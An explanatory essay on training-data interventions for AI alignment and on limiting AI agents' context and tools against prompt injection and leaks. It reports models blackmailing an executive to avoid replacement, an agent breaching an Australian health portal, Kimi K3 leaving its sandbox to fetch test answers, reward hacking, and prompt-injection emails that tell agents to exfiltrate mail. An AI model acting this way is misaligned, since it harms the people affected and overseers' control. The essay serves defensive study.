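A language model told in its instructions that it is an AI assistant has to predict what an AI would do next. Its training data include many stories about murderous robots and many papers about how AI systems might deceive their makers. In 2025, Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that training on such material could lead to *self-fulfilling misalignment*, in which predictions that AI will behave badly help to make it behave badly. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him as saying the idea is still "pretty hypothetical".

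Tice, Radmard and colleagues reported the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the material about AI. For one model, they used a word list to remove general discussion of AI and text about sinister non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000. The list flagged 9.3% of the data in the main stage of training and 7.9% in the final stage. The researchers replaced what they removed with repeats of the remaining documents to keep the total amount of data the same.

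Other models were trained on all the original text plus synthetic documents equal to about 1% of their training data. These documents, which included news articles, research papers and film plots, each described an AI in a high-stakes situation and explained why it made its choice. In one set of documents the AI behaved well, and in the other it behaved badly.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and a textbook on AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions, so the textbook questions test whether the effect spread to other situations.

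All the models then went through the same training, first on about two million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. In the last two columns, the models were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training data | Articles, before later training | Textbook, before | Articles, after | Textbook, after |
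|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| AI text removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Good AI added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| AI text removed, good AI added | 4.2% | 4.0% | 7.3% | 5.9% |
| Bad AI added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Bad AI added only at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% | 38.1% |

Removing text about AI clearly helped at first, but its advantage on the article questions shrank from 14 points to 6 after later training. The advantage from adding good examples also shrank, from about 36 points to 24, but remained large. Once a model had the good examples, removing the other text made little further difference.

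Models trained with added good examples scored two to four percentage points lower on average across seven tests of general ability, while the filtered model scored about one point lower. The researchers trained each model only once, so they couldn't tell how much of this was chance.

The effects of later training may also wear off. An earlier version of *Alignment Pretraining* reports that harmless further fine-tuning moved models back towards the rates they had shown before that later training. A company that adapts a model for its own customers could therefore bring back tendencies that the original developer thought it had trained away.

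### What the questions measure

A model that guesses on a two-option question picks the misaligned action half the time. The model trained on everything picked it 45% of the time, so it may have had hardly any preference. The result is therefore weak evidence that ordinary web text produces a model with bad intentions.

Some of the gap could also come from models favoring whichever option appears first. The researchers asked every question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. They report that the model trained on everything had the strongest such bias, though with most wordings their models picked the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. At 60%, position would decide about a fifth of the answers. That could raise a score of 31% to about 35%, so the bias probably explains only a small part of the 14-point gap.

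The more basic weakness is that each question states the honest option, while an agent halfway through a long task has to notice that it faces a choice at all. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that realistic tests would require long documents and tools, which their models couldn't handle.

The filtered model also did worse than the unfiltered one on a personality test for traits such as manipulativeness. The researchers suspect it had learned so little about how an AI should behave that its answers were closer to random. If so, the filter had removed good expectations about AI as well as bad ones.

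The researchers also tried adding old novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These improved the scores much less than the documents about high-stakes situations did, so the large gains may depend on the added text closely resembling the test.

### The case for keeping bad examples

Filtering out descriptions of bad behaviour also removes warnings against it. A reader's comment on *Alignment Pretraining* gives the example of *reward hacking*, where a model finds a way to score well in training without doing the task properly. A model that has never read about reward hacking may try it less often. But if it does discover the trick, it has no background knowledge that the trick is bad, and training may then make its behaviour worse.

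Tomek Korbak and colleagues studied an alternative to deletion in 2023. The developer puts a label in front of each piece of training text to mark it as good or bad. The model learns to predict what follows each label, and in use the developer always supplies the "good" one. In symbols, ordinary training teaches the model the mixture

P(text) = P(good) × P(text | good) + P(bad) × P(text | bad).

A perfect filter leaves only P(text | good). Labelling teaches both parts separately, and the developer asks for the first. The model then also has what it needs to recognise bad text, because by Bayes' rule

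P(bad | text) = P(bad) × P(text | bad) / P(text).

A model trained on filtered data can't make this calculation because it never learned what bad text looks like. This is essentially the earlier point about racist text.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) goes further and argues that training on toxic text can help even when the developer wants a model that never produces it. Tice and colleagues summarise the idea as saying that a lot of early exposure to a behaviour makes it easier to target in later training. If a model has a clear internal concept of toxic language, a developer can train the model to avoid it.

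One of Tice and colleagues' own results fits this surprisingly well. The model trained throughout on text about badly behaved AI was initially the worst of the first five in the table, but after later training it chose the misaligned action less often than either the filtered model or the one trained on everything. The timing seems to matter, because adding bad examples only at the end left the model worse than all of them. The researchers can't fully explain this, and a single training run is weak evidence for deliberately adding bad examples.

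Labels have their own weaknesses. A user who can write the start of the prompt can supply the "bad" label, so the method is unsuitable for an open-weight model that must not produce certain text. A label phrased as a denial may also fail. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that models can learn a document's claims imperfectly when the document contains negations. A model might therefore learn less than the developer hopes from a note saying that good assistants don't lie to their users.

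### Larger models and more realistic tests

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, also led by Korbak, reported an attempt to repeat the result with added documents. The team took a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, and trained copies on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about either good or bad AI. A third copy got neither set. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, without safety training.

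On the original two-option questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller, and they mostly disappeared in tests that looked less like the documents. In conversations, models trained on either kind of document behaved at least as well as the untreated copy. On one test of concern for human well-being, the documents about *bad* AI helped more. When the models worked as agents, for example on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, all three behaved about equally well on average.

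OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made questions of good conduct more prominent to the model, whether the fictional AI behaved well or badly. That would support keeping bad examples and count against the simplest version of self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model copies the AI it reads about. The team tested only added text, so its results don't show whether removing text about AI would help a model of that size.

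Anthropic had more success. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They concluded that safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats. When the model had tools in an unfamiliar situation, it seemed to treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fall back on what pretraining had taught it about how an AI would act. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

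The researchers then trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AI. None of the stories was about blackmail. After training on a large set of these texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

Either of two differences could explain why the benefit lasted at Anthropic and faded at OpenAI. At Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, which encouraged the same kind of behavior as the documents, whereas OpenAI left safety training out. The documents also differed. Anthropic's explained a whole character and the reasons for its choices, and many of the stories described the AI's thoughts.

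Baines and colleagues tested how much disagreement between documents and later training a model can tolerate. They invented a world in which an AI decides which crew gets each trading voyage. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter that shares out the work fairly, and another described dispatchers who pick the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned a model with 110 billion parameters on 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice. When the principles later conflicted, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time.

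The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheaper crew. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite having trained on 190 million tokens of documents about it. In conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so a developer who relied on asking it about its principles would not have noticed the problem.

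Rules that appeared only in the documents had a limited effect on the model's behavior. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples illustrated five of the charter's seven clauses. The model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on the charter. That is a real gain, but 53% is much too low for a developer who needs the model to obey a rule.

The ship-dispatching world is artificial, and Baines and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once. They also expect AI companies to have better methods than the public ones they used. Still, real training data probably contain far more than 2% of examples that reward something slightly different from what the developer intended.

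### Choosing whether to delete, add or label

The evidence for adding text is strongest when later training agrees with the text but doesn't settle every case. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand. Adding text also lets a developer improve a model it already has, whereas removing text means training again from the start. When Tice and colleagues added good examples only in the last billion tokens of training, the model chose the misaligned action 9.4% of the time after later training, almost the same as when they spread ten times as much text over the whole run.

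Anthropic says it has applied its techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. These included better example conversations and more varied reinforcement learning, so the improvement in those models isn't due to the documents alone. Training on three million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas cut the average rate of misconduct on three such tests from 22% to about 1%. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, without added documents, improved behaviour well beyond the areas they trained on.

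Labelling makes most sense when a model's task requires it to recognise bad conduct. A model that moderates a forum, for example, must be able to recognise harassment, and the forum's owner controls the instructions it receives. Like filtering, labelling needs an accurate classifier, but its mistakes do less harm because a mislabelled harmless document stays in the corpus.

Deletion looks weakest as a way to give a model good intentions, and more promising as a way to remove facts that would help a badly behaved model avoid being caught. Tice and colleagues cite detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help the model infer when someone is watching. Training on good examples of honest AI wouldn't remove that knowledge, but deleting the discussions might, at least until the model finds them in a web search.

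## Does limiting what an AI agent can see and reach make it safer?

Restricting an agent's data and tools makes it leak less and can stop attackers from taking it over, although the strictest methods also stop it from finishing many ordinary tasks. Restrictions can also limit the damage when the agent itself misbehaves, but only if somebody has checked that they work.

An AI agent collects its own data while it works, unlike the model in the earlier lending examples, which used only columns the lender had chosen in advance. The agent picks search terms, opens files and reads whatever comes back, so nobody can review its inputs beforehand, and it may find facts that a developer filtered out of its training data.

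What an agent reads can also change what it does. Unlike a figure in a credit model's income column, an email can contain an instruction, such as to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The agent's language model receives that instruction in the same stream of text as its user's request, and may follow it. Security researchers call this kind of attack *prompt injection*.

A developer can restrict an agent's context, which is what it sees, or its tools, which determine what it can do. An assistant that can read a calendar but can't send messages may have access to a lot of information but be unable to send it to anyone except its user. Context and tools overlap in practice. A web browser brings text into the agent's context, but it also sends out an address with every request, and the agent could write private data into that address.

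### Matching the information to the task

The same fact can be fine to share in one situation and wrong in another, so a fixed list of forbidden facts doesn't suit an assistant that does many jobs. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed *contextual integrity* in 2004 as a way to judge flows of information instead of facts. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five features of a flow: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and on what terms it is shared. A flow is proper if all five fit the norms of the setting.

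Suppose a patient asks an assistant to book a doctor's appointment about her migraines. The assistant may tell the clinic which medicines she takes, on the understanding that the clinic will keep this confidential. If the clinic's booking system has a field for her religion, filling it in would share the wrong type of information. Sending the list of medicines to her employer to explain her absence would share it with the wrong recipient. If the clinic sells the list to an advertiser without her consent, it breaks the confidentiality terms under which it received the list.

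In *AirGapAgent*, Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) built an assistant on this idea. They invented 20 people, each with a profile of 26 facts, and eight tasks, such as booking a restaurant table or answering questions before a doctor's appointment. They had a language model label which facts were appropriate to share in each task and checked its labels, which marked no fact as appropriate for all eight.

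An ordinary assistant received the user's whole profile, with an instruction to share only what the task required. AirGapAgent divided the work between two models. A *minimiser* read the task and the profile and picked out the facts the task needed. A second model, given only those facts, then talked to the other party. Nothing the other party said could reach the minimiser.

The other party asked for facts either plainly or with an invented reason, such as an alien invasion. The table shows the percentage of proper facts each assistant shared and the percentage of private facts it withheld.

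| Assistant | Proper facts shared, plain request | Private facts kept back, plain request | Proper facts shared, invented reason | Private facts kept back, invented reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, ordinary | 98.9 | 94.4 | 98.2 | 45.2 |
| Gemini Ultra, AirGapAgent | 88.7 | 97.2 | 87.3 | 96.7 |
| GPT-4, ordinary | 79.6 | 93.8 | 100.0 | 31.4 |
| GPT-4, AirGapAgent | 78.9 | 97.0 | 88.9 | 86.8 |

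The ordinary assistants protected private information fairly well until someone gave them a pretext for revealing it. Hiding the facts from the model worked much better than telling it to be discreet. With Gemini Ultra, hiding them reduced useful answers by about ten points. If a clinic needs a fact that the minimiser left out, the design lets the agent ask the user for permission to use it.

The minimiser depends on a clear description of the task. When Bagdasarian and colleagues gave it only a general category (recommendations, for example) instead of a specific task such as suggesting a film for tonight, the average share of private facts it withheld fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. For films, the share fell from 95.7% to 50%. For the doctor's appointment, it stayed at 100%, presumably because a doctor needs most health information anyway. Proxies were a problem here too, since an assistant that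 couldn't see someone's name or sex could sometimes guess it from their email address.

### What newer agents leak

Developers can also train a model to judge what information it should share. In an early test cited by *Loyal Agents* (2026), GPT-4 revealed private information in the wrong setting 39% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes training models on only about 700 synthetic examples and rewarding them for reasoning correctly about what to disclose. This substantially reduced improper disclosure on a separate human-labelled test, and the models remained about as good at their tasks. *Loyal Agents* describes training for a harder situation, in which the other party has opposing interests and probes for information, as a car dealer might try to learn the most a buyer would pay.

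AI agents still often leak sensitive information in office work. In *CI-Work* (2026), each task mixed four facts the recipient needed with four too sensitive to pass on. The rate of violations ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3, both models from early 2025. Agents that passed on more of the necessary facts also tended to leak more (correlation of about 0.4), so an agent may have a low leakage score simply because it shared very little.

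Results from more recent models suggest that this trade-off is not fixed. *AgentCIScope* (2026) found that agents running on Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 generally finished their tasks and leaked relatively little, while agents running on Gemini 3.8 or Kimi K3 often leaked much more with similar task success. Leakage also depended on the software around the model, with Claude Opus 5 leaking less in Anthropic's agent program, Claude Code, than in another program, OpenClaw. Repeating a task also gave agents more chances to leak. If an agent leaked in 10% of independent runs, the chance of at least one leak in five runs would be 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

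Users may not notice these leaks. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) found that most of them happen on steps where the agent completes its task but tells the recipient more than they are authorised to know. It proposes having the agent consider, at each step, who will receive the information and what they could infer from it. This cut privacy failures by 53% to 80%, but agents also finished fewer tasks, and the size of that drop varied by model.

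All these methods still rely on a model's judgement, including the minimiser's, so a stranger who can influence that judgement may be able to get around them.

### Limiting the damage from hostile text

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out a computer security principle for programs that might go wrong. *Least privilege* means giving a program only the access its task requires. An agent that summarises invoices doesn't need to be able to pay them, and if it has no access to the bank account, an attacker who takes over the agent can't use it to steal money.

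Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an unsupervised agent should do no more than two of these in a session: read untrustworthy text, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with outsiders. If an email assistant does all three, a spam message could tell it to collect private emails and send them to the attacker. The company running the assistant could prevent this by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, keeping private data away from it, or having a person approve each message to a new recipient.

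An agent can sometimes change which two properties it has during a session. It might research a question on the open web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens company files. Meta warns that people may approve requests without reading them, and that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes.

The rule is also crude. An email assistant that ignores strangers will miss new customers, and one that needs approval for every reply saves its user little time. *Information-flow tracking* is more precise because it follows each piece of data through the agent's work and blocks only particular uses of it.

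### How labels stop an email attack

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system from Microsoft called FIDES. Each piece of data carries one label for who may read it and another for whether its source is trusted. Anything made from several pieces inherits the strictest combination. A summary of two emails is trusted only if both emails are, and the people allowed to read it are

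readers(summary) = readers(email 1) ∩ readers(email 2),

meaning those who may read both.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise her recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. An attacker wrote one of those emails and included an instruction for the agent to send her latest private message to an outside address.

In a simple version of the system, the agent's context starts out trusted because it contains only the user's request. It becomes untrusted once the agent reads the emails, since anybody can write an email. Ordinary software outside the model then blocks any message the agent tries to send. An attacker can't persuade this software to make an exception, because it checks only the trust labels, not the content of the email. But it also blocks the user's summary.

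FIDES gets round this by hiding the emails from the model that makes the plan, called the *planner*:

1. The planner fetches the emails. The system stores their text and shows the planner only a name for it, such as "emails_0".
2. The planner asks an isolated model, which has no tools, to summarise emails_0. The system stores the summary under another name.
3. The planner sends the stored summary to the manager without having read it.

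The software allows the message because no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it or the choice of recipient. It also checks that the recipient is allowed to read every email used in the summary. If the manager can read both emails but a colleague, Ana, can read only one, the summary can go to the manager but not to Ana. The attacker can still spoil the summary, for instance by telling the isolated model to leave it blank.

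Sometimes the plan depends on what an email says, for example when the user wants a calendar entry added if anyone has asked for a meeting. The isolated model can then send the planner just a yes or no. An attacker can make that answer wrong but can't fit a new instruction into it.

The labels follow data but not the decisions an agent bases on it. If an agent books a cancer specialist only when a test result in the mailbox is positive, anyone who sees the booking learns the result. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean that, once an agent had read anything private, nearly every action outsiders could observe would be forbidden.

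CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, works in a similar way. One model turns the user's request into a short program before it sees any outside data, and an interpreter checks where each value came from as the program runs. Its creators report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL doesn't alter the model, so companies can use it with commercial models whose parameters they can't see, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out. But its guarantees depend on the surrounding software being correct, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports weaknesses in its defences.

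### The cost in finished tasks

The FIDES team used the same test, AgentDojo, which simulates four kinds of work. The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Work | Simple agent, no checks | Simple agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
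| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Attacks using hostile text succeeded 152 times against the simple agent without checks and never when the checks were on. Averaged over the four kinds of work, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks, while the unprotected agent completed 84%. Some of the loss occurred because GPT-4o had difficulty working with hidden text. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

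A better model can't recover all of the loss. Many of the banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for example to schedule a payment. An attacker wants the agent to do the same thing, and a rule that considers only where text came from can't distinguish a real bill from a forged one.

Later systems have had similar trouble. *SPA* (2026) makes the agent plan before it reads anything, and only four of 949 attacks succeeded against that design. Adding flow checks stopped those four but cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 53% to 29%. That loss would outweigh the added security for most office work, but a bank might accept it, since all four attacks were in the banking tasks.

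These figures may also understate how much the checks help today, because AgentDojo's attacks have become too easy. *APPA* (2026) notes that leading models now resist them without any defence. In its own tests, agents without the checks completed 90% to 92.5% of tasks, but 30% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded. With the checks on, no attack succeeded. *APPA* keeps agents useful by suggesting another way to finish when a check blocks a step. Without those suggestions, one agent completed only 35% of a set of company tasks.

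*SPIDES* (2026) estimates that protection also roughly doubles the cost of running an agent that uses a web browser, from between $0.17 and $0.66 per task to between $0.37 and $1.42.

Dividing the work among several agents can help, because untrusted data read by one agent need not taint the others. In simulations, *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that giving the sensitive tools to particular agents reduced the loss of useful work. But the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents, from up to 45 for ten agents to up to 190 for twenty.

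### When the agent itself misbehaves

The dangers described so far come from somebody else's text, but an agent can also do harm when nobody attacks it. *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study, put 16 models in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the agent read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the agent few other ways to avoid replacement, so these rates are weak evidence of how often such things would happen in a real office.

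An agent that never saw the emails about the affair couldn't have used them to make the threat, and one that needed approval for outgoing mail couldn't have sent it unnoticed. Telling the models not to use personal information as leverage was less dependable, since it made blackmail much rarer but didn't stop it.

It is harder to say which restriction should have applied. An agent that manages email has to read email, and a human secretary with the same job would also learn secrets. Labels on data might not have helped either, because the agent sent the threat to the executive himself, and any sensible label would let him read about his own affair. If the company treated internal email as trusted, a check like the one in FIDES would have let the message through. The blackmail does violate contextual integrity, since nobody shares a mailbox on terms that allow it, but somebody would have to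 turn that norm into a rule that software can check. And hiding the affair would leave the agent just as willing to use the next secret it found. Kutasov and colleagues later tried to change that willingness through training at Anthropic.

Agents have since gone beyond their intended access in real systems. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research team had an agent study public spending on medicines in June 2026. The agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for health statistics and opened public and non-public files. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July and quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles as saying that it happened after the agent was denied information. The portal held aggregate data, and investigators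 have found no sign that the agent saw anyone's personal records. The AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page adds that the agent wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the government on 10 September.

The research required only published figures, but the agent could reach much more of the internet. Only the portal's own security kept it from the other files, and Marles compared that security to a fence that wasn't particularly high. Security built to keep out ordinary visitors may not stop an agent that keeps trying. If OpenAI had limited the agent to a list of approved public pages, and enforced the list outside the model, the Australian portal's weak security would have mattered much less.

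Limits on access don't catch every kind of misuse. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report that OpenAI's wider review found agents using Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. OpenAI said the information was public and found no sign of a break-in at the commission. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling what it is authorised to do there.

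In the other case, Frontier Security, an American startup, was testing how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could defend computer systems, in an environment the startup believed was sealed. According to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, the model found that it could reach GitHub, a public code-sharing site, then downloaded the test's own files and searched them for solutions. The Next Web (2026) attributes the open connection to a configuration error and notes that Kimi K3 did not hack anyone, whereas models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently escaped test environments and broken into real companies' systems.

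Both the model and the test's configuration contributed to the incident, though people disagreed about which to blame. The incident provides little evidence about whether a closed network would have contained the model, because the network was open. To catch such an error, somebody has to try the connection from inside the test environment before the model does. The restriction was meant to keep the test valid, and its failure would have made the model look better at security than it was.

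### When an agent needs the missing fact

Hiding information can also cause harm, because an agent may need that information to recognize that an action is a mistake. In one of the FIDES banking tasks, the user asked the agent to change her password if it saw a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions came from outsiders, so the system hid them and left the amounts and dates visible. GPT-4o decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. The test counted this as a success. If the description had said "rent", the agent would have changed her password needlessly, and the labels would not have prevented it.

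The summary for the manager could do more harm if one of the emails were a colleague's complaint that the manager has been harassing her. An assistant that read the complaint might notice the problem and ask the user what to do. The FIDES planner has not read it, so it sends the summary as requested. The label for permitted readers would prevent this only if somebody had marked the complaint as off limits to the manager.

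Dividing a job among agents creates the same risk. If one agent looks up which elderly customers live alone and another books sales visits, each sees an ordinary office task. An agent that saw the whole plan might recognise that the company was targeting people who are easy to pressure.

Asking the user can fill such gaps, but Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of confirmation requests and can be tricked into approving them. It is therefore best to ask only before actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a message or moving money.

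When the main worry is the agent's own judgement, removing a tool often makes more sense than hiding a fact. An assistant that can read a harassment complaint but can't send mail can still warn its user. If hostile text takes over the assistant, the assistant may mislead the user, but it can't send the contents of her mailbox to anyone.
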